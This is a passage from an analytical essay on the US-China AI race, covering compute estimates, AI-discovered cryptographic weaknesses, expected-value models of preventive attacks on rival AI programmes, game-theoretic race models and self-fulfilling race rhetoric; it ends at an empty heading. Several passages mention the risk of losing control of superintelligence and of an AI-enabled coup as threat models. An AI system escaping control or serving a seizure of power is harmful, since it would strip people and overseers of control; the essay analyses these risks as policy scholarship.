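Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger has a wide margin of error, from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or between 3 and 12 percent of Colossus 2. They also found two other Chinese sites that probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Comparing single sites can also mislead, because companies can spread work over several data centres and use chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the *South China Morning Post*, puts the computing power that China can use through foreign cloud services at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026. That is about 12 times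 Horinger's capacity and nearly as much as Colossus 2's. It would grow to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but much of it would disappear if America stopped the rentals.

China would then depend more on its own chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

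These figures are consistent with China being able to imitate each new model fairly soon but struggling to keep pace if progress came to depend on running millions of AI researchers at once. So they support Graylin's scepticism if AI keeps improving as it has so far, and Amodei's case for chip controls if it starts to improve itself.

### Two companies, one discovery

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet messages secret and proves who sent them. The companies said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and that they had told the American government promptly. Five months earlier, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks only on a proposed signature scheme and a simplified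 version of a common cipher, and those attacks affected no system in use.

The discovery supports the view that a lead in AI could be worth a great deal. If the flaws are serious enough, a government that alone knew about them might read its rivals' secrets or impersonate their officials, and it would have no reason to tell anyone.

The two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which also counts against the idea of a lone winner. An advance that seems to belong to one laboratory may be within reach of every laboratory with a similar model. However, both companies are American and reported to Washington, so the contest between states may so far have one winner. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and if such discoveries depend mainly on how good a model is, Chinese companies might be able to make them within a year. The companies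 are withholding their methods and the exact timing, so outsiders can't tell how alike the two discoveries were.

The remedy partly supports both sides of the argument about countermeasures. Newer encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses, so defenders already have a countermeasure, as Fearon would expect. But they still have to install it, which Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to do over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Many banks, hospitals and government departments will probably be slower. New encryption also can't protect messages that a rival has already copied and stored.

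### How wide the disagreement is

Specialists' estimates of the prize range from a modest military advantage to control of the world. They also disagree about timing. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, whereas Mueller, who uses a more demanding definition of AGI, does not expect it before the 2030s. Fearon thinks only something like mind control would cancel nuclear deterrence, while Pimpale thinks cheap engineering might do so within a decade. None of these writers argues that a lead of a few months, at today's pace of progress, would let America or China dominate the other.

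Much of the remaining disagreement is about how likely one country is to achieve a decisive lead. Suppose the prize would be 90 on a scale of 100 if a country achieved such a lead, and 10 otherwise. Someone who gives the lead a 5 percent chance should put the average prize at 14, and someone who gives it a 50 percent chance should put it at 50, though the two could agree about every fact in the public record. No representative survey shows how many specialists hold each view, and people who write about decisive advantage are probably more worried about it than their colleagues.

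Nobody can measure the prize directly, because it is the difference between two outcomes and at most one of them will ever happen. A government can't test a disarming strike without starting a nuclear war. Much of the relevant evidence is also secret, because navies don't reveal how well they can track submarines. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* points out that the strengths and weaknesses of the newest models are known mainly to the companies that build them. Even someone who knew all these secrets would know only the present balance. The prize also depends on how many decoys, satellites and secure data centres each country builds over the next ten years, and that will depend partly on how large its leaders think the prize is.

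## How a belief about the prize enters a decision to attack or hold back

Since nobody can measure the prize in advance, a government that is thinking of attacking a rival's AI programme has to rely on an estimate. Suppose it thinks the rival will win the race with probability *q* if nobody interferes. It expects to lose *L* if that happens, as a share of everything it now has, and it expects an attack to cost *K* on the same scale. Attacking looks better than waiting if

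*q* × *L* > *K*

Suppose a government sees an even chance of its rival winning, so *q* is 0.5, and expects to lose 0.3 of its current position if it attacks. If it thinks that losing the race would take it from 50 to 40 on a scale of 0 to 100, *L* is 0.2. Its expected loss from waiting is then 0.1, so it holds back. If it thinks it would fall from 50 to 5, *L* is 0.9 and its expected loss from waiting is 0.45, so it attacks. With the same *q* and the same loss from attacking, it would attack whenever *L* is above 0.6.

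This calculation leaves out the true loss. A government that would really lose 0.2 but expects to lose 0.9 attacks, losing 0.3 to avoid an average loss of 0.1. One that makes the opposite mistake holds back and accepts an even chance of ruin. *q* and *K* are beliefs too, so errors can cancel out. A leader who exaggerates both the prize and the enemy's retaliation may still make the right choice.

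The inequality also assumes that an attack removes the danger completely, whereas most attacks would only delay a rival. If bombing data centres cut the rival's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.3, the attacker would gain 0.2 × *L*. For a government that expects to lose 0.9 if the rival wins, that gain is only 0.18, less than the 0.3 it would lose by attacking. So to justify an attack, a government needs to believe both that the prize is large and that force would work.

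### How the facts can correct a belief

The true size of the prize still matters if leaders learn about it in time. Suppose the same government thinks there is an 80 percent chance that *L* is 0.9 and a 20 percent chance that it is 0.2. The average is 0.76, so the expected loss from waiting is half that, 0.38, and the government is ready to attack. Then its rival spends a year putting its best AI into its armed forces and gets no better at finding submarines. If that result is four times as likely when the loss is small as when it is large, the government should now think the two equally likely. The average falls to 0.55 and the expected loss from waiting to 0.275, so the government holds back.

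*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, expects China to learn a good deal through spying, because it has capable spies and American AI projects probably can't keep them out. Whether Chinese leaders believe that American superintelligence would disempower them is therefore "closely related (but not identical)" to whether it would. The paper also offers a counterargument, that influential people in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. Even if spies steal a model's test scores, their government still has to judge what the scores mean for the balance of power, and a sceptic and a believer could reach quite different conclusions from the same scores.

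In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr opposes proposals to deter rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. He argues that intelligence about a rival's AI is too unreliable to justify a war and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Rendall and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can count AI the way analysts count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong.

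Timing is also a problem, because the best evidence of what AGI does for its owner will come after somebody has it, when it may be too late for a preventive attack. A government that acts early has to rely on the weakest evidence. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty could make the pressure to attack especially strong, or could discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and date they don't know. Much depends on the leader's temperament. One who plans for the worst will put 0.9 into the inequality even if 0.2 is just as likely, while one who wants proof will wait.

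### When leaders would be most tempted

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines these pressures from a political rather than a technical perspective. It assumes rapid progress towards AGI and works through three scenarios in which a state might use force.

In *Import AI 430*, the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder, Clark (2025) quotes four main variables in the decision to attack or hold back. They are the kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well different preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The expected shift in power affects both *q* and *L*. A strategy's effectiveness determines how far an attack would reduce *q*, and its cost is *K*. The belief that conflict is inevitable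 includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands, so it raises *L*. It also makes peace look less valuable, since war may come later on worse terms.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's gains to last. If the gains were large but brief, a state that came second could endure a few bad years and then catch up. If they were lasting but slow to arrive, it would have time to adapt, negotiate or find out that its fears were exaggerated. Clark concludes that the risk falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as most technologies do.

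Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low, but they think a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both judgements but makes the comparison about preventive attacks, which could be much smaller than wars.

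The finding about monopolies is plausible even though the state with AGI is ahead. That state knows that the technology works, may lose less by attacking, and can see its rival getting close. Suppose that before anyone has AGI, a government puts *q* at 0.3, *L* at 0.5 and *K* at 0.3. Its expected loss from waiting is 0.15, which is less than *K*, so it holds back. If it gets AGI first, it may put the chance of its rival catching up at 0.8 and the loss from attacking at 0.2. Its expected loss from waiting is now 0.4, so it attacks, even though its view of *L* hasn't changed. If this is right, a leader who believes the winner takes all could be more likely to attack after getting AGI than before.

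"Low" is a judgement, not a calculated frequency, since there are no past wars over AGI to count. There is good reason for it, though, because a leader would have to hold several beliefs at once. In a passage that Clark quotes, the RAND researchers write that leaders "might roll the iron dice" (a phrase the German chancellor used in August 1914) if they believed that AGI would shift power decisively and irrevocably, that the enemies who gained from this wanted to destroy them, that force could prevent the shift, and that they could avoid a general war. If each belief had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of a leader holding all four would be about 6 percent. They probably aren't independent, because frightened leaders often persuade themselves that force will work.

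Clark thinks the paper leaves government advisers with two bad options. Convincing leaders that AGI will be as powerful as its builders expect may make an attack more likely, but keeping quiet will leave the leaders unprepared. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that for deterrence, the pace and consequences of AGI matter less than what decision-makers believe about them. He advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military and coercive potential if its rival is insecure. However, he doubts that the American government could do much to calm expectations, because it has little influence over them compared with companies seeking investment. His advice is easiest to follow if the prize is modest, because if it is enormous, an honest official would have to either say something alarming or say nothing and let foreign spies find out.

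### The same belief in models of a race

A government can race harder before it attacks anyone, and its belief about the prize affects that decision too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause and take full precautions. A state that pauses moves more slowly but can still get there first. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of losing control of the AI, a figure that draws on surveys of researchers.

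In the model, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so the winner's advantage, *W*, is the size of the prize. It runs from 0, when losing is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes all. If anyone loses control of a superintelligence, both states suffer a harm, *C*, which can be greater than 1 because human extinction would be worse than losing a race. The other variables are the gap in capability between the two states and the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When uncertainty is low, a small advantage in capability nearly guarantees victory.

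If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. At the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues use, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to about 82 percent. This is a strong temptation, and the size of the prize determines how bad a catastrophe has to be to outweigh it. Their formulas give these results for the equal states:

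| Winner's advantage, *W* | Both race | Both can pause, but only if each trusts the other | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *C* below 1.6 | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | *C* below 0.8 | *C* from 0.8 to 5.9 | *C* above 5.9 |
| 0.4 | *C* below 0.04 | *C* from 0.04 to 2.9 | *C* above 2.9 |

Lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 therefore halves the range of *C* in which racing is unavoidable, and lowering it to 0.4 almost eliminates that range. A smaller prize makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because over a wide range of *C* the states face a trust dilemma, in which each will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race.

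A state that is behind is harder to restrain. Suppose the winner takes all and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader would be willing to pause on its own once *C* passed about 1.4, but the laggard would keep racing until *C* reached about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. If *W* were 0.7, the laggard would stop at about 2.2. Greater uncertainty also makes restraint easier. In the contest between equals, doubling it lowers the *C* at which a joint pause becomes possible from 1.6 to 0.8, about as much as lowering *W* to 0.7 does.

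Roussel and colleagues note that states act on their perception of reality, but apply this only to *C*, the cost of losing control. They argue that this perceived cost is rising and that a moratorium is becoming more plausible. Their evidence includes a 2023 letter with over 30,000 signatures calling for a six-month pause, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several governments set up in 2023 and 2024. Most of this evidence concerns researchers, voters, and officials who have since left office. The current American president's beliefs matter more for the model, and he has played down such warnings.

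The same point about perception applies to *W*, though this extends their argument and is not one of their findings. Suppose *C* is 1 and the winner's advantage is really 0.4, but both governments believe it is 1. They will race, and each will get an average payoff of 0.53. If they knew the truth and trusted each other, they could both pause and get 0.8. One mistaken government would be enough to cause the race, because it would race whatever its rival did, and the rival would then do better by racing too, even though it had the right value of *W*.

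Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result with fewer variables. The country that develops AGI first gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both pay *c* if either of them accelerates at the expense of safety. If only one country accelerates, the slower one has a probability *x* of winning anyway, which is less than a half. Both countries accelerate, whatever they expect of each other, if

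(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Here *A* − *B* is the prize, and 0.5 − *x* is how much a country improves its chances by accelerating while the other doesn't. If *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.1, a prize of 0.9 makes the left side 0.27, so the countries race. A prize of 0.3 makes it 0.09, and they can cooperate if they manage to coordinate.

The RAND researchers also let the game run for many rounds, in which countries earn ordinary returns from AI until somebody develops AGI. With a prize of 0.9, if AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving each year, a country will stay careful only if careful development earns it at least 0.17 a year more than reckless development. If the chance is 10 percent, about 0.02 is enough. A government that hears AGI is imminent therefore has more reason to race, even if its estimate of the prize stays the same.

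Abraham and colleagues write that the contest between America and China depends on the two countries' shared perceptions of risk and reward. But they assume that both countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it, and they leave differing perceptions for later work. Roussel and colleagues also leave differing beliefs out of their model. So both models show that the size of the prize matters if governments perceive it correctly. It is fairly safe to infer that misperception would matter too, because a player in a game can only act on the payoffs it thinks it faces.

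Neither model includes the option to attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does include sabotage, and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium when America and China play only once. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more reason to hold back.

### What a boast reveals

A government may doubt that AI will ever be decisive and still feel more threatened when its rival says it will be, because it learns much more about the rival from that claim than about the technology.

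The loss a government expects if its rival wins, *L*, depends on what AI could do and on what the rival would do with it. Suppose Chinese officials see a 40 percent chance that AI will let the winner control the loser, and expect to lose nothing otherwise. They think America would use such control mildly, for instance to win trade disputes, and put the damage at 0.4. *L* is then 0.16, and with even odds of an American victory, the expected loss from waiting is 0.08. Now suppose an American president says that the winner will dictate to everyone else. The officials still see a 40 percent chance that AI will give the winner control, but they now put the damage at 0.9. *L* rises to 0.36 and the expected loss from waiting to 0.18. If covert sabotage carries an expected loss of 0.1, it is now worthwhile, but an open attack with an expected loss of 0.3 still is not.

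The speech can also change the officials' second-order beliefs, meaning what they think the Americans believe. If the president really thinks the prize is everything, America will probably spend more and take more risks to win, which raises *q*. America may also be more willing to attack a Chinese project that gets too close. Chinese officials who consider the prize small would then have to prepare for an opponent who considers it huge, and Washington could take their preparations as proof that China shares its view.

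How much a boast should change anyone's mind depends on why the speaker made it and how much it reveals about the loser's fate. Donald Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is weak evidence on both counts. Dario Amodei's plan for an alliance of democracies is more specific, and the Chinese Communist Party could take the plan as a threat to remove the party from power. But Amodei runs a company and cannot decide what the American government would do with a victory.

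Reassuring words may not undo the damage done by boasts about winning the AI race. Mueller argues that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences can nearly always find words or actions that fit what they already suspect. A Chinese official who distrusts America will probably remember the boasts and treat an offer to share the benefits as propaganda. Mueller also expects actions to count for more than words when the two conflict, so export controls may have affected Beijing's view of American intentions more than any speech did.

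Not every boast makes an attack more likely. A country that shows off weapons it already has may deter its enemies, because it raises the cost of attacking, *K*. A country that boasts about what its AI will do in five years raises *L* but leaves *K* unchanged. It tells its rival to expect a terrible future and implies that this future would be easiest to prevent now.

### Why leaders may still hold back

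Rendall and colleagues worry about preventive war but give several reasons to doubt that it would happen. One is that superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This may well be the main reason nobody has attacked so far. It depends on what leaders believe, since a leader who dismisses superintelligence puts *L* close to zero. But Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk war if the other side's AI was evidently improving itself very rapidly. Sceptical leaders could then change their minds within weeks, leaving little time to negotiate. The same complacency may also lead them to neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

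Leaders can believe that AGI would be powerful and still expect to lose little by coming second, in which case *L* is small. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let America build AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and make better use of it. An attack would then destroy research that China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also expect to lose little because they doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

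Nuclear retaliation is a more serious objection, because it can make beliefs about the prize irrelevant. *L* cannot exceed 1, which means losing everything, so the expected loss from waiting cannot exceed *q*. If a government sees a 50 percent chance of its rival winning and expects to lose 0.6 by attacking, it should hold back even if it is sure that the winner takes all. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine America or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop an activity that looks harmless.

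But an attack doesn't always lead to nuclear war, and *K* depends on how likely leaders think nuclear war is. Suppose it is the only harm a country risks by attacking, and it would destroy everything the country has. With *q* at 0.5 and *L* at 0.9, the government would accept up to a 45 percent chance of nuclear war. Few leaders would accept that much risk, because most people would survive foreign domination. A leader who thinks nuclear war is ten times as bad as domination should put *L* at 0.1 and would accept a risk of up to 5 percent, which is still frightening for a decision that might rest on a misjudgement.

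In reply to the nuclear objection, Rendall and colleagues argue that America risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The example supports them only in part. John F. Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, whereas a president worried about Chinese AI might have only disputed estimates. Kennedy also chose a naval blockade over bombing, accepting some risk of nuclear war but trying to keep it low.

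AI could also change how confident leaders are that an attack would succeed. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that if both sides can hack each other's military systems, neither will be sure its own weapons will work, which would make peace slightly more likely. But Rendall and colleagues fear that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already got into its systems. Both could be right, since hacking makes leaders cautious only if they suspect it.

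The last objection is that the targets may be out of reach. America's AI industry is large and spread out, and Mueller thinks that crippling it would take more than a few small attacks. An attack big enough to do so would be impossible to hide and might provoke nuclear retaliation. Smaller, more ambiguous attacks, such as cyberattacks, sabotage by agents or the assassination of researchers, might not provoke it, and the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible. Mueller adds that if an attack is cheap enough, a government has little reason not to try it, even with a tiny chance of success.

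Beliefs about the prize may therefore matter more for sabotage than for war. Suppose bombing a rival's data centres would cut its chance of winning by 0.3 and cost 0.6, including the risk of nuclear war. A government would refuse even if it expected to lose everything should the rival win. Now suppose a covert cyberattack would cut the rival's chance by only 0.05 but cost 0.02. A government that puts *L* at 0.2 would hold back, because the benefit of 0.01 is less than the cost, while one that puts *L* at 0.9 would expect a benefit of 0.045 and go ahead. But the rival might find out who did it and retaliate, which could lead to a war that neither country would have chosen to start. A leader who ignores this risk has set the cost, *K*, too low.

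Countries can make such attacks less attractive. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that progress doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Mueller warns that companies may resist, because duplicating equipment is inefficient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) go further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, proposing that America prepare to get through the transition to AGI safely, whatever course it takes. America would protect its own AI industry and develop ways to counter new weapons that its adversaries built with AI. A country that could do both would be harder to attack, and it would have less reason to attack others because it would have less to fear from coming second.

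## When talk of a race can make the race real

A speech about winning the AI race may change what a rival builds long before anyone thinks of attacking. If the speech causes a rival that was holding back to start racing, the speaker will seem to have been right all along.

### Merton's bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named this pattern and defined it as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in new ways, which then make the belief true. His example was an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its debts. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, it fails within two days. Merton thought wars could begin like this too. Two nations come to believe that war is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive"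 ones, and their growing stockpiles help to bring about the war they expected.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) tightened the definition to require that a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and that at least some of the people involved don't realise that their belief caused what happened. Police officers who attack a crowd that would have gone home quietly, and then take its resistance as proof that it was violent, meet both conditions. British drivers don't meet the second, since they know they keep left only because everyone else does. An official who says "we are racing because they are" may not see that the other side is racing because of him.

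The first condition is not met if China would have built AI at the same speed whatever Americans said. In that case, the Americans who spoke of a race only made an accurate prediction.

### Three ways it could happen

Talk of a race could lead a rival to start racing. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that describing AI as an us-versus-them contest wins government support at home but also gives China a reason to join a risky arms race. The talk would then have made the race real, even though the prize could still be small.

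Talk of a race could also make losing worse by leading the winner to seek dominance. A country that would have used its lead in AI to sell software might start planning to rule others after years of hearing that the winner will. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a narrative in which whoever reaches something like AGI wins, because they will use it for strategic gain. That claim depends on the winner's intentions, so people can make it true by adopting those intentions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that Dario Amodei, in an essay that year, hoped for military superiority leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up. They think this gives Beijing and Moscow clear reason to worry.

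Finally, talk of a race could make a country's own leaders treat restraint as defeat, even if nobody in the rival country is listening. Chatham House (2023) warned that an aggressive, race-like posture could lead states to sidestep ethical rules, or to follow them only to get ahead. Lawfare quotes American lobbyists who defended a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as important in the race against China, and advertisements saying "we can't let China get the upper hand". This argument doesn't always work, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop the moratorium.

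### How a speech could start a race

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race or hold back. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

This is a trust dilemma: a state should hold back if its rival does, and race otherwise. If *p* is the probability that the rival races, holding back is the better choice only if

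4 × (1 − *p*) > 3 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p*

which means that *p* must be below one third. The threshold is well under a half because the two possible mistakes have different costs. A state that races against a rival who would have held back loses 1, while a state that holds back against a racer loses 2. Biggs explains bank runs in the same way. A depositor who withdraws money from a sound bank loses little, but one who leaves it in a failing bank may lose everything.

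A government that puts *p* at 0.2 expects 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. Suppose the rival's president then announces that his country will win the AI race, and the government raises *p* to 0.5. It now expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it races. The president sees this and races too, because racing against a racer yields 2 and holding back yields 0. If he had no programme and only wanted to please voters, his speech has started the race, and both states get 2 instead of 4.

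In the other versions, the talk changes the payoffs. Suppose talk of domination lowers a loser's payoff from 0 to −3, and each state has an even chance of losing if both race. Holding back against a racer then yields −3, and mutual racing yields 0.5. The threshold falls from one third to about 0.22, so a government that puts *p* at 0.3 would switch from holding back to racing without changing its mind about the rival's plans.

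Suppose the payoffs are the original ones, except that voters punish a leader for holding back, which lowers the leader's payoff by 1.5 whatever the rival does. Mutual restraint then yields only 2.5, less than the 3 from racing alone, and holding back against a racing rival yields −1.5. The leader should race in either case, and no promise from the rival can change that.

That last game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The simplest way to turn the original game into one is to swap two payoffs, so that racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. A government that puts *p* at 0.2 would then expect 3.6 from racing and 2.4 from holding back. It would also race at any other value of *p*, so a speech that changed only the government's view of its rival's plans would not change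 its decision.

If America and China were in a prisoner's dilemma before anyone spoke of a race, talk can't have caused the race. But talk can create a prisoner's dilemma, as it does when voters learn to see restraint as defeat. An analyst who looked only at the resulting dilemma would wrongly conclude that the talk had done nothing.

### Which game it is

The two games differ in whether a state would rather have the most powerful AI to itself or have nobody build it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a well-informed state would choose the second. Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about their survival. Katzke and Futerman start from the same assumptions and derive dangers that a racing state would have to survive one after another.

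The first risk is a preventive attack. Secrecy would offer little protection, because the data centres would be easy to see. A rival that can't keep up by stealing the technology also has more reason to use force. The second risk is loss of control, which is most likely during the very rapid progress that a decisive advantage would require. The third is a coup, which could end the liberal democracy that the winning country had raced to protect. Even an obedient superintelligence would make a coup much easier, because it would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens.

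Katzke and Futerman conclude that America and China face a trust dilemma. In one of their examples, America sees a 10 percent chance that building superintelligence would end in disaster, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. America considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as that disaster, so it builds. If it had put the chance of China building at 5 percent, it would have waited. A few alarming speeches could raise its estimate from 5 percent to 20.

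But their argument can also imply that talk matters less. Their payoff table, if read as a trust dilemma, gives a state 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint against a racer. A state should then hold back unless it thinks the chance of the other racing is above eight in nine, and very few speeches could persuade it of that. Talk is most likely to start a race if leaders think racing is dangerous enough to avoid, but not so dangerous that they would hold back even if they expected the rival to race.

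Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They call AI a "stag hunt", another name for a trust dilemma, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. One of their reasons is that many people can use an AI model at once, as they do with DeepSeek's free models. This reasoning works well for medicine or office software, but less well for military superiority, which two rivals can't both have.

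The case for a prisoner's dilemma is strongest if leaders think the dangers are small. Suppose a leader values nobody building superintelligence at 0, having it alone at 1, and losing control of it at -4. The leader would then rather build it alone than have nobody build it if the risk of losing control is below 20 percent. A leader who puts the risk at 2 percent therefore sees a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at 30 percent sees a trust dilemma. Donald Trump has played down warnings about these dangers, so he may well see a prisoner's dilemma.

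Distrust of China can also seem to justify racing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that China has consistently accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop others from enforcing the obligations. A government that behaved like this over AI would race while its partner held back. But China's record on trade is weak evidence of how it would treat a technology that might destroy it, because a country that breaks a trade agreement to subsidise its steelmakers faces no such danger from the steel.

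Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for a huge American programme even though he thought Beijing had not yet grasped the importance of AGI. Either he thought America should race even if China didn't, as a prisoner's dilemma requires, or he thought China was bound to start soon. In the second case, his essay may have helped prompt China to start.

Another possibility is that racing isn't worthwhile even when the rival races. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly", although the people involved plainly are racing and say so. If she is right, they are racing almost entirely because they believe they are in a race.

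### From an early warning to an anthology

Some scholars describe the effect of race talk as securitisation, which means declaring an issue a matter of survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents, and traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 WIRED article. They consider the phrase stronger than "AI race" or "AI competition" because it presents the other country as a threat serious enough to require exceptional measures.

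According to the reviewed literature, companies and security agencies did much to frame AI as a security issue in America, while in China the central government did so to mobilise local officials, businesses and the public. Each country's rhetoric then reinforced the other's. The greatest danger identified in the review is that the military rhetoric becomes self-fulfilling and ends in a real war. The review is good evidence of what scholars think, but weak evidence that either government reacted to the other's words. Searching for "AI cold war" also tends to find critics of the phrase.

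He and Heeks also give reasons why securitisation might be justified. Exceptional measures are reasonable if the threat really is exceptional. Most advances in AI have military uses as well as civilian ones, and governments and defence companies have invested heavily in them.

People began to worry about race talk almost as soon as it started. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was dated 15 November 2017, less than 11 weeks after Vladimir Putin's lesson for schoolchildren. It considered the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. It also accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small number of researchers and China announcing its ambitions. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) went further, warning that the narrative reflected a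 mistaken view of the real risks of AI and "introduces significant new risks as a result".

By June 2026, enough people shared this worry that the Bennett School of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge had published a book of essays on it, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the book and used to be head of policy at the AI company DeepMind. She calls the idea of a zero-sum arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race will act accordingly, she writes. Since nobody knows where the finish line is, their only rule will be "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". Harding accepts that countries will compete over AI anyway, so her claim is mainly about restraint. The historian Lawrence Freedman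 adds that domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as geopolitical necessity can.

The anthology set out to challenge the idea of an arms race, so agreement among its contributors isn't independent confirmation. And if talk of a race has already made the race real, knowing that the talk was once false may not help, because a state whose rival has started to race still gets 2 from racing and 0 from holding back. Harding recommends the space race as a model because diplomats turned it into a rivalry with rules, but the White House used the same race as its model of winning.

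### Why talk may matter less

The rivalry may have produced the talk of a race. Transformer reports that American fears of losing an AI race emerged after Beijing published its 2017 plan. The United States and China would still disagree about Taiwan and trade without any talk of a race. The National Institute for Public Policy doubts that agreements would do much to reduce the rivalry.

Research on other prophecies gives this objection some support. Biggs reviews studies of American banks before federal deposit insurance. Runs did force sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but there is little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for Merton's story, the banks that failed had already differed in important ways from those that survived. Solvent banks kept the confidence of large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances.

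Governments resemble large depositors. They have spies and satellites, and they know that politicians exaggerate. To raise *p* from 0.2 to one third, a speech must be at least twice as likely to come from a president who is racing as from one who isn't. If a president who is racing would give the speech with 90 percent probability and one who isn't would give it with 75 percent, *p* rises only to about 0.23. Four such speeches would raise *p* just past one third if each were independent evidence, but speeches by the same president rarely are.

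Boasting may even deter a rival from racing. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses, but if neither swerves, both die. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing alone 5, restraint against a racer 1 and mutual racing 0. A state should then race if it thinks the probability *p* that the other will race is below a half, and hold back if it thinks *p* is above a half. A speech that raises the rival's estimate of *p* from 0.2 to 0.6 therefore makes it hold back. This works only if the rival thinks mutual racing is worse than losing, and a government that expects the winner to dominate it is unlikely to think so.

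High stakes can also be a reason for caution. Merton mentions the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour and so fails to come true. If warnings of a disastrous race led Washington and Beijing to agree on limits, the race would never happen and the warnings would look foolish. Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down was an attempt at something like this. In her collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the risk comes from a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other. If so, officials who refused to discuss the stakes could make such misjudgements more likely.

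### What would tell the versions apart

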